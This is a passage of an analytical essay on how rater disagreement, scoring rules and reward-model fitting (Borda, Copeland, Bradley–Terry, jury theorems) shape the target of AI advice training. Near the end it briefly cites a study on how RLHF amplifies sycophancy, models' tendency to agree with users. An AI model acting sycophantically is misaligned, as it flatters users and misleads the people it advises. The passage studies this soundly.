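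Physicians disagreed on 28 percent of the cases with missing information and 13 percent of the clear ones, yet these labels explain only about 3 percent of the variance in disagreement because they are weak predictors of disagreement in any single case. Better information might still prevent a much larger share of disagreements. If physicians had disagreed as rarely on the cases with missing information as on the clear ones, there would have been about 31 percent fewer disagreements in this part of the data.

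That estimate assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement. Nobody tested this by adding the facts and asking the physicians to judge again. Physicians may also have applied different criteria to the different kinds of conversation, and some criteria are harder to judge. The experiment would be easy to run on advice. For the woman and her father, a researcher could add his diagnosis, the new salary and whether a brother lives nearby, and see whether the raters agree more.

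The odds ratio of 1.01 doesn't rule out that contested standards increase disagreement. Ambiguity in medicine usually means that the evidence doesn't settle a question, and physicians can agree that a good response should admit this. Raters with different standards may agree about every fact and still score a response differently. HealthBench's fixed criteria also left physicians little chance to disagree about what a response ought to do. Disagreement did rise when a criterion's wording was more normative, but this explained only about 1 percent of the variation.

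### Severity and order

A rater who is always one point stricter than the others lowers every response's mean by the same amount. If each score is the sum of the response's quality q and the rater's leniency b, the mean score of a response is q plus the average of b across the raters. When all raters score both of two responses, the average of b cancels out of the comparison:

(q₁ + average b) − (q₂ + average b) = q₁ − q₂

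Suppose one rater gives 5 to a reply that urges the woman to stay and 3 to a reply that urges her to go. A stricter rater gives them 4 and 2. The means are 4.5 and 2.5, so the first reply still ranks higher. If the second rater instead gives them 2 and 5, the means are 3.5 and 4.0, and the second reply ranks higher. Raters' disagreement can change which reply ranks higher only if they disagree about the order of the replies or how far apart they are.

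Differences in rater severity leave the ranking of responses unchanged only if every rater scores every response. When developers divide the responses among raters, a response can rank higher because a lenient rater scored it. Psychiatrist A's average score for boundaries was 1.69 points higher than psychiatrist C's, so two equally good responses could get very different scores if A scored one and C the other. Severity also matters when a response must reach a pass mark. Two physicians who would rank a set of responses identically can still disagree about whether to pass those that fall between their thresholds.

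In the study by Jafari and colleagues, psychiatrist C gave a 2 for boundaries to all but 28 of the 360 responses. If a developer averaged the three psychiatrists' scores, C's scores would lower nearly every mean but have almost no effect on which response ranked first. The 28 exceptions can belong to at most 28 of the 90 messages, so on at least 62 messages C gave all four models' responses the same score, and A's and B's scores alone would determine the order. C's scores for the exceptions averaged about 3.6, which would raise such a response's mean by roughly half a point compared with a 2 from C.

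In these data, C's scores for boundaries therefore look like severity. But they came from C's requirement that a response explicitly remind the user that they are talking to an AI. A didn't require this, and few responses did it. If a model began to include the reminder in some responses but not others, C's scores would spread out, and C and A might rank the responses in opposite orders. Comparing rankings can reveal a contested standard only if the responses differ on the disputed point. A developer who tests only the current model's usual output may conclude that a rater is merely harsh and adjust the rater's scores by a constant, which hides the conflict.

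### What more raters can and cannot do

Averaging over more raters is the usual remedy for low agreement. With r as a single rater's ICC, the panel formula treats the remaining share of the variation, 1 − r, as error. If the raters' errors are independent, averaging k raters divides the error by k. The reliability of the average is then r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

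For the three psychiatrists, r was 0.269 across all eight factors.

| Number of raters | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.92 |

A panel of thirty raters corrects for carelessness, because one person's slip has little effect among so many scores and other people's slips tend to offset it.

However, the formula treats anything peculiar to a rater as error, including a considered standard. Suppose half of all raters would give the reply that urges the woman to stay a 5, because they put her father first, and half would give it a 1, so that the overall mean is 3. The mean of three randomly chosen raters could be anywhere from 1 to 5. With thirty raters it would usually fall between 2.3 and 3.7, and with three hundred, between 2.8 and 3.2. Adding raters makes the mean more stable, even though none of them thinks the reply deserves a 3. Jafari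 and colleagues raise the same problem with their own data, where an average may not reflect any psychiatrist's clinical judgment.

The stable mean also depends on which population the raters come from. If 70 percent of raters put the father first instead of half, the mean settles at 3.8. Adding raters makes either estimate more precise, but it can't show which population a developer should ask.

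A larger panel is still useful if the developer keeps the individual scores. In HealthBench, 94 percent of cases had exactly two physicians, so almost every disagreement is one physician against another and could be either a slip or a deep division. With thirty raters, a slip would appear as one stray score and a division as two clusters of scores. A researcher can use the clusters to decide where to run the other tests, but they don't prove that the standards are contested, since the two groups may have guessed differently about a missing fact.

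### Agreeing on the value and choosing differently

Asking raters a more neutral question, such as which value a response serves, might avoid conflicts of standard. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether agreement on that question would lead to agreement about the advice.

A language model wrote four replies to each of a set of everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a user's best friend, Maya, is holding her 30th birthday party, and the user is behind on an important presentation for work. Two replies recommend going to the party, one out of loyalty to Maya and the other because handling both commitments will build the user's reputation. The other two recommend staying home, one because the presentation is a test of competence and the other because real care for Maya must be sustainable and a worn-out guest can't be warm or present.

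In a validation survey, 42 people read replies that each recommended an option and expressed a value. Without knowing the intended labels, they identified the option in 98 percent of cases and the value in 94 percent. The paper also reports 92 percent for replies that pair a value with the option it normally favours and 88 percent for replies that pair it with the opposite option. Those two figures can't average to 94, so at least one of the three must be wrong, but readers clearly agreed about most replies. The task was easier because the researchers had selected dilemmas with two sharply opposed values. Most of the 200 dilemmas they started with involved conflicts between more closely related values, such as care for one person and a family's stability.

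In the main study, 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read replies from three different AI advisors to each of eight dilemmas. They chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision.

| What the advisor's reply matched | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| The participant's stronger value, but not the option that value normally favours | 40% |
| Both the value and the option | 31% |
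| The option, but not the value | 29% |

Readers most often chose the advisor who shared their value but argued from it for the option it would normally oppose. Sharing a value was therefore not enough to determine which reply a reader preferred. Park and colleagues suggest that people may look to an advisor for an alternative they hadn't considered.

The evidence is indirect because participants said whom they would ask, not whose advice was right. The researchers also inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have picked the supposedly opposing reply because they agreed with it. A direct test would compare what people would do when they agree about which value each option serves. The validation survey included both questions, but the reported results cover only how people read the replies.

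Still, this could happen with the woman and her father. Two raters may both put his welfare first, but one concludes that she should stay, and the other that she should take the job because the salary would pay for better care than she could give. They may agree once they learn what the job pays and what care costs, in which case they were missing information. If they still differ, they probably disagree about whether paying for a parent's care fulfils a duty to look after him.

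### Whether instructions and discussion can settle it

Better methods remove some disagreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend clear instructions, practice rounds with feedback, tasks short enough not to tire raters, and small pilot studies to find ambiguous wording. When a project needs a single answer, raters can discuss each disagreement or let another person break the tie. Ariel and Laban obtained high agreement with fixed rules, even from outsiders, which suggests that such methods can work well on a narrow question.

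Kraus and Kroll argue for these practices but don't measure agreement before and after applying them. In their case study, 80 people judged whether questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. The participants had studied an example and done a practice question, and the researchers had excluded six others who failed an attention check. Krippendorff's alpha was still only 0.21, so training and screening can leave a great deal of disagreement in place. The low alpha doesn't show that they are useless, because the 50 questions were unusually hard. The researchers had chosen ones on which two automatic classifiers disagreed.

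Kraus and Kroll think developers should resolve disagreement on tasks with an observable answer, such as counting how often a name occurs in a document, but keep it as information when raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience. They retell the story of a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by type of violence. Its raters reached the high agreement the project aimed for, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. They had learned to apply the scheme consistently, but it no longer matched what most viewers mean by violence.

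Jafari and colleagues are more sceptical about adjudication, in which raters or an arbiter settle each disputed score. One of their three reasons is that 90 minutes of calibration had not been enough and more might only produce conformity. That remains untested, because the psychiatrists never met again to discuss the responses they had disagreed about.

Their next reason is that adjudication would force one psychiatrist to give up a clinical outlook. That is plausible for the dispute between A and C over boundaries, but two psychiatrists who disagree only because they picture different patients can compare their assumptions without either giving up their outlook.

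Finally, Jafari and colleagues object that adjudication assumes there is a correct answer for discussion to uncover. Psychiatrist B told them, "There's no blood test for a good response." This is the strongest of the three reasons, but it doesn't apply to everything in a piece of advice. If one rater overlooks a dangerous claim about medication, there is a correct answer, and a colleague can point out the mistake. But an arbiter who rules on whether an AI must always say that it isn't a professional is choosing a policy.

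Discussion is useful even where a standard seems to be contested, because it shows whether raters keep their views after hearing the other side. It is also the best way to find out that two raters have been reading the same criterion differently. The risk of conformity comes mostly from asking the group for an agreed score. Raters could instead explain their reasons to one another, score again alone, and repeat the scoring some weeks later. A rater who changed a score after learning a missed fact would probably keep the new score, while one who had merely given way to the group might return to the old one.

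## How the scoring rule selects the target

Someone asks an AI model whether to lend money to their father again, although he has never repaid a loan. Raters compare four responses:

- A advises refusing the loan.
- B advises helping him because he is family.
- M recommends a gentle limit and more talking.
- P replies that only the person asking can decide.

Fifty-five percent of the raters think good advice should protect the person from being used, and they rank the responses A, M, P, B from best to worst. The other 45 percent put family duty first and rank them B, M, P, A. Every rater gives 9 points to their first choice, 6 to M, 4 to P and 2 to their last choice, and calls a response wise only if it scores at least 8.

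If all the raters know the same facts and would give the same scores again next month, their disagreement is a conflict of standards. M is a middle answer that every rater finds tolerable and none would call wise.

### One set of judgments, three targets

If a developer puts each pair of responses to a majority vote, A wins because it beats each of M, P and B by 55 to 45.

The developer can instead pool all the comparisons and count how many each response wins. The table shows the share of raters who prefer the row's response to the column's. The last column is the sum of each row, which is the response's expected number of wins if a randomly chosen rater compares it with each of the other three.

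| | Over A | Over B | Over M | Over P | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 1.65 |
| B | 45% | – | 45% | 45% | 1.35 |
| M | 45% | 55% | – | 100% | 2.00 |
| P | 45% | 55% | 0% | – | 1.00 |

M comes first because every rater prefers it to P and it wins 45 percent of its comparisons with A. A loses 45 percent of its comparisons with every opponent because the smaller group of raters ranks it last.

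Mean ratings also select M, but only by 0.15. M's mean is 6.00, compared with 5.85 for A (0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 2), 5.15 for B and 4.00 for P.

Scores from a rubric don't depend on the sizes of the two groups. If a rater from the smaller group writes the criteria and gives most of the weight to family duty, B can score highest even though 55 percent of raters rank it last.

Whether A displaces M depends on the size of A's majority. Let q be the share of raters who rank A first. M's results don't depend on q, because everyone gives it a 6 and it wins (1 − q) + q + 1 = 2 comparisons. A's results improve as q rises.

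| Rule | A overtakes M when | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | q > 1 − q | Over 50% |
| Mean rating | 9q + 2(1 − q) > 6 | Over 57% |
| Pooled comparisons | 3q > 2 | Over 67% |

When the majority is 60 percent, mean ratings select A and pooled paired comparisons select M. A developer who switched from ratings to comparisons would therefore change the target even if no rater's opinion changed.

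Mean ratings depend on how strongly raters feel, while the other two rules use only the order of the responses. Suppose every rater gave M a 5 instead of a 6. No rater's ranking would change, so pooled comparisons would still select M, but its mean would fall below A's and B's. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that two populations can produce the same comparison data while differing in which response benefits them more on average, so a developer who has only the comparisons can't tell which population the raters come from.

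But ratings may partly reflect how people use the scale, as well as how strongly they feel. If the larger group gave A a 10 instead of a 9, A's mean would rise to 6.40, above M's. Some people never give the top mark, and that habit could determine whether A or M becomes the target.

Pooling can also override a majority's preference when no response is a middle answer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, red second and green last, while two rank red first, green second and blue last. Pooling their pairwise comparisons gives red 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2. Most prefer blue to each of the other colours, but red wins overall because nobody ranks it last.

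### Why fitted rewards follow the pooled count

Developers who train a reward model on paired choices usually get the pooled rule without choosing it. A loss function measures how badly a model fits its training data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of machine learning systems that combine people's preferences, describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules. *Differential Voting* (2026) likewise treats the choice of loss as the choice of a voting rule.

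The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model. With r(y) as the reward for response y, the model's probability that a rater prefers y to z is

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Fitting this model to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda score, the share of its comparisons that a response wins. In the loan example, the scores are 0.67 for M, 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.33 for P. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a language model against a reward model. The central identity is much older, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The short proof below adapts theirs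 to candidates that raters compare equally often.

Take one pair of responses, y and z. Let p be the share of raters who prefer y, and let d be the difference in reward, r(y) − r(z). The loss on this pair is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to choices that raters often make. Its derivative with respect to r(y) is σ(d) − p, the predicted share of raters who prefer y minus the actual share.

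At the best fit, no small change to r(y) can reduce the total loss. The rates for all of y's pairs must therefore add up to zero, which gives the first-order condition:

sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of p(y, z)

The left side is the number of comparisons the model predicts y will win, and the right side is the number it actually wins. The fitted rewards make the two equal for every response.

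It remains to show that more wins mean a higher reward. Count each response as tying with itself, which adds one half to both sides because σ(0) = ½. The left side is now f(r(y)), where

f(t) = sum over all candidates z of σ(t − r(z))

The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t. If one response wins more comparisons than another, its value of f must be higher, and so must its reward. The same steps work in reverse, so the rewards and the Borda scores rank the responses in the same order.

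For the loan example, solving the condition gives rewards of about 0.53 for M, 0.16 for A, −0.16 for B and −0.53 for P. Only the differences between rewards matter, so these values are centred on zero. The fitted model matches M's total even though it gets each of M's individual comparisons wrong.

| M compared with | Raters who prefer M | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 59% |
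| B | 55% | 67% |
| P | 100% | 74% |
| Total wins | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The model wrongly predicts that most raters prefer M to A. More data would not correct this error, because no set of four rewards can reproduce the raters' choices. Exactly 55 percent of raters prefer A to M, and the same share prefer A to P. To match both figures, M and P would need the same reward, but every rater prefers M to P.

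The proof uses only the shares of raters, so it doesn't matter why those shares differ from 0 or 100 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity or a momentary slip. If 45 percent of choices favoured B, the fitted rewards would be identical whether some raters held a different standard or the same raters wavered from day to day.

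The result is different if a developer trains the reward model on the ratings themselves by least squares, which minimises the total squared difference between the model's scores and the raters' scores. For any set of ratings, the single score that does this is their mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that such a model converges to mean ratings, so M would score 0.15 higher than A in the loan example.

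Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that pooling comparisons gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the 55 percent ranked the responses A, P, M, B instead of A, M, P, B. M would then win only 1.45 comparisons, P would win 1.55, and A would lead with 1.65. Even raters who don't dislike M could do this if they realise that it is A's main rival.

### What the theorem assumes

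The theorem assumes unlimited data. The developer must know what share of raters prefers each response in every pair, and every pair must appear equally often or in proportion to a known sampling scheme. Real data fall far short of this. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that each rater sees a small part of the material and only a few raters see any given response. The fitted order may then reflect which raters happened to judge which responses.

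A further assumption is that each response has its own reward, which training can adjust without affecting any other. Real reward models compute every reward from shared parameters, which lets them score responses that nobody has judged. Sharing parameters can change the target. Suppose a reward model uses only one feature of the four loan responses, how strongly they urge the person to help, and the reward must be a linear function of it. A has the value 0, M and P have 0.5, and B has 1. In every pair that differs on this feature, 55 percent of raters prefer the response with the lower value. The fitted reward therefore falls as the value rises, and A ranks first. M can't rank first under any such reward, because its value lies between those of A and B.

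*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies the same problem for rewards that are weighted sums of many features. It reports that such a reward can't, in general, reproduce the Borda ranking, and that it can fail to follow a consistent majority ranking even when every pair has the same number of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues recount a result showing that the fitted reward may rank two responses the wrong way round even when every rater prefers the same one. This can happen because training has to find one set of weights for all the comparisons, and getting a unanimous pair right may reduce accuracy too much on other pairs.

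Some of these failures have technical remedies. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the usual fit with a linear program, a method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of constraints. Under its stricter set of constraints, any solution ranks a majority winner first if there is one, but a developer still has to decide whether the majority view is the right target.

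The last assumption is that the set of candidates is fixed. M's lead over A depends on that set, since A would come first if P were not in it.

### Majority votes before fitting

According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent systems collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The reward model then has to fit preference shares of 0 and 100 percent.

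The proof still applies, but a response now gets one full win for each pair in which most raters prefer it, and none for the other pairs. Ranking responses by these wins is the Copeland rule.

| Response | Pairs won by majority | Expected wins in pooled comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.65 |
| M | 2 | 2.00 |
| P | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 1.35 |

Taking majority votes first makes A the target. It also moves B from third place to last, below a response that neither group rates highly. B is the favourite of 45 percent of raters, but it narrowly loses every vote, and a narrow loss counts the same as a unanimous one.

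With this preparation, a majority winner always comes first under the Copeland rule, because it wins every pair and no other response can. But there may be no majority winner. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, Z, X, and a third rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Each response wins one pair, so the Copeland rule gives a three-way tie.

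Majority votes also remove any limit on the size of the rewards. In the loan example, A now wins every vote, so the fit improves each time A's reward rises further above the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a finite solution without changing the order of the rewards. The gap between A and M then depends on the strength of the penalty, and would be the same if 99 percent of raters had preferred A.

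### One label per pair

The Borda theorem implies that ordinary reward modelling can fail to rank a majority winner first. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, seem to prove the opposite. They show that ordinary reward modelling ranks a majority winner first whenever one exists, provided each pair of responses has at most one label recording which response a rater preferred. They consider one label per pair the usual practice. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite this result alongside the Borda theorem.

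Both results are correct, because they refer to different majorities.

| | Borda theorem | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per pair | Enough to know every rater's share | At most one |
| Recorded support for A over M | 55% | 0% or 100% |
| Meaning of "majority" | More than half of all raters | The one rater who labelled the pair |
| Resulting rule | Borda | Copeland, applied to the recorded labels |

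When each pair has only one label, a single rater's judgment counts as the majority vote for that pair, so fitting the data gives the Copeland rule. The guarantee therefore applies to a response that wins all its recorded comparisons, which may not be the response that most raters would prefer if all of them had judged every pair.

In the loan example, these are often different responses. Suppose a different randomly chosen rater labels each of the six pairs. A wins all three of its comparisons with probability 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 17 percent. The probability is 0.45 × 0.55 × 1, or about 25 percent, for M and about 9 percent for B. In the remaining half of cases, no response wins all three. M is therefore recorded as the majority winner more often than A, although most raters prefer A. Over many repetitions, M would average 2.00 wins and A 1.65, the same as in the pooled count.

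Xiao and colleagues say that with only one label per pair, their result doesn't extend to majority consistency, the requirement to rank first any response that more than half of raters rank first, because single labels can't show which response that is. They describe the good behaviour of current practice as a largely incidental result of the cost of labelling. For developers who can afford several labels per pair, they recommend taking the majority vote before fitting, which does secure majority consistency.

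The one-label assumption is also fragile in practice. A dataset might contain a thousand requests about lending money to relatives, each with one label on its own pair of responses. If the reward model barely distinguishes these requests, it in effect has a thousand labels on a single pair, with about 55 percent favoring refusing over the gentle limit. The comparisons are then pooled again, which restores the Borda ranking. In Dong and colleagues' mathematical version of this idea, the win rate a reward model can fit for a pair is an average over all the pairs it can't distinguish from that one.

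### Responses that are not on any list

Dong and colleagues object that most work applying voting theory to reward models assumes a fixed list of candidates, as in an election, although a language model can write an endless variety of responses. They argue that the model's internal representation of a response determines which responses count as different candidates. In the earlier one-feature example, M and P counted as the same candidate, although every rater preferred M.

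A more detailed representation can also increase the reward model's error. Dong and colleagues split this error into two parts. The part that comes from treating different responses as the same shrinks as the representation becomes more detailed. The part that comes from preferences no single set of rewards can reproduce tends to grow, because the model can distinguish more of the responses about which raters conflict. In experiments with synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chat responses, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. None of these datasets concerns personal advice, where conflicts may be more or less common.

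The objection changes what the Borda theorem means but doesn't refute it. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score as the probability that a random rater prefers a response to a randomly drawn candidate. This definition doesn't need a complete list of candidates, but it does need a source of them, usually a language model. The target therefore depends partly on that model, since a response scores well by beating what the model tends to write.

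Training may also lead to a response that no rater has seen. A fifth response to the loan request might advise refusing the money but offering to pay one of the father's bills directly. If both groups gave it an 8, it would beat M under every rule and every rater would call it wise. A reward model trained on the other four might rate this response highly or far too low, and the theorem doesn't determine which. M is the best response under the pooled rule only among those listed, so an unlisted response could still satisfy both standards better.

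Dai and Fleisig adapt the voting criteria to rewards that must cover unseen responses. Under their definition, a reward model passes the test for majority winners if it scores one response above another whenever the raters' average reward for the first is higher by some margin. They present this as capturing majority preference, but the test uses average rewards, not the number of raters who prefer each response. If the loan ratings are read as the raters' rewards, M has the highest average and would win by this definition, although most people prefer A. A developer who reports that a reward model respects the majority should therefore say which definition of majority applies.

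Another difficulty arises when "target" means a kind of response, such as all those that advise refusing the loan. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, proves that one kind of response can win a large majority of comparisons with another and still have a lower average reward. Suppose every response that advises helping has a reward of 0. Of the responses that advise refusing, 90 percent have a reward of 3, and the other 10 percent insult the father and have a reward of −40. The insulting responses have such a low reward because raters almost never choose them. Refusals then win about 86 percent of comparisons, but their average reward is −1.3. The Borda theorem is about the ranking of individual responses, so a developer can't infer from a category's high win rate that its average reward is high.

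### How training enlarges small gaps

M's lead of 0.15 over A in mean ratings is small, but training can make it decisive. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, the trained model gives a response with a probability proportional to

base probability × exp(β × reward)

The base probability is how often the model gave that response before this training, and β is the strength of optimization. Dividing M's probability by A's gives the odds of M against A. Training multiplies these odds by exp(β × 0.15), which is 1.16 when β is 1 and about 20 when β is 20.

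Suppose the base model gives all four loan responses equally often, and the developer uses the mean ratings as rewards. The table shows how the trained model's behaviour changes as β rises. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen rater would call a randomly chosen response wise.

| β | M | A | B | P | Mean rating | Called wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 5.25 | 25% |
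| 1 | 41.3% | 35.5% | 17.6% | 5.6% | 5.69 | 27% |
| 5 | 67.3% | 31.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 5.94 | 18% |
| 20 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.99 | 3% |

The mean rating rises at every step, so a developer watching only that number would see steady progress. The share of replies that raters call wise rises slightly at first, because training removes P faster than A, then falls sharply as M replaces the other replies. When β is 20, the model gives B about once in 25 million replies, although 45 percent of raters call B wise.

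Fitting rewards to pooled comparisons increases M's lead over A from 0.15 to about 0.37. The larger lead multiplies the odds of M over A by 1.45 when β is 1 and by about 1,800 when β is 20.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. If the developer divided all the mean ratings by 9, M's lead would shrink to about 0.017, and a β of 20 would multiply the odds by only 1.4. Two developers who report the same β may therefore be optimizing at very different strengths.

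Weak optimization preserves more variety but also more of the base model's tendencies. If the base model gave A ten times as often as M, A would still lead by more than eight to one when β is 1. When β is 20, M would lead by two to one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object to both extremes, because a weak penalty for departing from the base model gives nearly all the probability to the response with the highest win rate, while a strong penalty keeps the trained model close to probabilities that come from predicting text. Nobody chose those probabilities to reflect raters' views fairly.

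## The majority view as the target

For any request, the majority target is the response that more than half of a stated group prefer to each alternative when the two are compared directly. Developers who take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model aim for this response. In the loan example, it was the advice to refuse, which 55 percent of raters preferred to every alternative.

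The definition must specify whose majority counts. Developers have votes from the raters they hired, but they may want the majority view of the model's users, of experts or of the public. If most of the hired raters are young graduates who moved away for work, they may tell the woman with the job offer to go, while most users in her country would tell her to stay. Ghafouri and colleagues found that even within one pool, dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on almost a fifth of prompts.

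A small panel can also disagree with the majority of the group it is drawn from. Suppose 55 percent of the public prefer one response to another. In a randomly drawn panel of three people, most will prefer the less popular response 43 percent of the time. This falls to 37 percent with eleven people and about 16 percent with 101.

### Whether majorities tend to be right

The best argument for following the majority is that majorities are often right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, formalized this idea in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the modern version. Suppose raters choose between two responses, one of which really is better. If each rater has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their errors are independent, then a majority is more likely to be right than a single rater. As the group grows,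 the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty.

Suppose three raters judge independently and each is right 70 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78 percent of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Each rater is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
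|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 92% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% |
| 45% | 43% | 37% |

If raters are wrong more often than not, adding raters makes the majority worse.

The theorem's most controversial premise is that a right answer exists. When a question has a right answer, such as whether a drug dose is safe, eleven physicians voting separately are more likely to catch a mistake than one. According to the encyclopedia, the premise doesn't require an objective moral truth. A norm that a society had already settled would be enough, as long as it didn't depend on the vote.

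Raters who never meet may still not be independent, because they can make the same mistakes after reading the same misleading evidence or learning the same way of thinking. Calibration and discussion add to these shared influences but may also make each rater more competent, so overall they could raise or lower the majority's accuracy.

The clearest measurements of shared error come from language models answering questions with known answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of legal questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent. When several models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Panels of model judges have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026)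 found that a panel of nine supplied only about as much independent information as two judges would. Human raters may share fewer errors than models, but a developer can't assume they share none.

The theorem also covers only two options, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes in its list of Condorcet's original assumptions. A developer can apply it to each pair of responses, but the pairwise verdicts may form a cycle in which no response beats all the others.

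### What fails when standards conflict

If no fact settles which standard is right for the loan request, it is meaningless to say that a rater is right about it 70 percent of the time, and the theorem doesn't apply. A developer could ask a narrower question that has a right answer, such as which response makes the person less likely to lose money, but that question leaves out what the raters disagree about. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about elections. Voters may be deciding who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and until someone specifies which, it is unclear what a correct result would be.

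Suppose one of the two standards is right, so that raters who hold it judge the loan correctly and the rest do not. The chance that a randomly chosen rater is right is then the share of people who hold the right standard. That share exceeds one half only if the majority's standard is the right one, which is what the argument was meant to establish. If the smaller group is right, a randomly chosen rater is right 45 percent of the time, as in the last row of the table, and a larger panel makes a wrong verdict more likely.

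The votes themselves can't show which of these situations a developer is in. Under the theorem's assumptions, the probability that a majority is right depends only on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the formula

1 / (1 + (q/p)^d)

where p is each adviser's chance of being right, q is 1 − p, and d is the number of votes by which the majority won. With 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall. After an 8–6 vote the figure drops to 84.5 percent, the same as if only two advisers had voted and both had agreed.

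If 100 independent raters are each right 70 percent of the time and they split 55 to 45, the formula gives the majority a 99.98 percent chance of being right. But such raters would produce a vote that close only about once in a thousand tries. When a large pool of competent raters keeps splitting 55 to 45, the more likely explanation is that the theorem's premises are false. The raters may be barely better than chance on this kind of question, or they may hold two different standards.

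### The democratic argument

Another argument for using the majority view doesn't depend on there being a right answer. Political philosophers distinguish decisions that are likely to be correct from decisions reached by a fair procedure, in which everyone has an equal opportunity for influence. When an AI model advises millions of people, somebody has to decide how it does so. If the company that develops the model decides alone, its users have no say, whereas a majority vote at least counts each person's view equally.

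This argument supports following a majority of users or the public, but not a majority of hired raters, whom nobody chose to represent them. It also counts against leaving the decision to experts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people may judge better than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could object to being ruled by the rest. Physicians can show they know more than other people about drug interactions, but it is much less clear how they could show they know more about what a daughter owes her father.

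The main objection is that advice to one person isn't a collective decision. A country needs a single election result because everyone will live under the same government. The woman and her family have to live with her choice between the job and her father, but most of the people who voted on the best response to her request don't. The model also doesn't have to give everyone the same advice. Even if a majority prefers family duty, it isn't obvious that she should hear only that view.

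The objection is weaker where advice affects other people, or where a developer needs one rule for everyone. A business partner has a stake in whether a model should help a user deceive them. How readily a model sends people to a doctor may affect the whole health service. A public majority has some standing on such questions, but much less on whether she should take the job.

### Several responses with majority support

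A majority may also approve of more than one response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants judge responses to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had responses from three AI models, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not. They could accept all three responses or none.

On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 percent), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. A rule that keeps only one response per prompt would discard at least one response with majority support on each of these 85. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, the rule would keep a response with pragmatic advice, which all three participants accepted, and discard one that weighed moral principle against obligations to an employer, which two accepted.

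On 44 prompts there was no unique winner because the leading responses tied. Ties then have to be broken by an arbitrary rule, which can distort the overall results. Responses in position A won on 57 prompts, those in position B on 36 and those in position C on 14. But their total acceptances were close, with 220 for B, 212 for A and 193 for C.

At least two responses won majority approval on 79 percent of prompts, which Chua and colleagues interpret as evidence that several coherent views coexist. The figure alone doesn't show this, because chance would produce nearly the same result. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65 percent. If those acceptances had been distributed at random, each response would have had about a 72 percent chance of approval from at least two of three people, and at least two responses would have passed on about 80 percent of prompts. Participants'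 written reasons are better evidence of coherent views, but the published examples are only illustrations.

The sample is small, and the researchers don't claim that it represents Malaysia. They also didn't train a model, so the study can't show what an optimizer would do with a single-winner score. Accepting a response also isn't the same as preferring it, since two people might accept both Gaza responses and still agree on which is better. The study does establish that the format matters, because raters who must choose one response will always produce a winner, even if most of them would have accepted another.

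### Reward models on divided pairs

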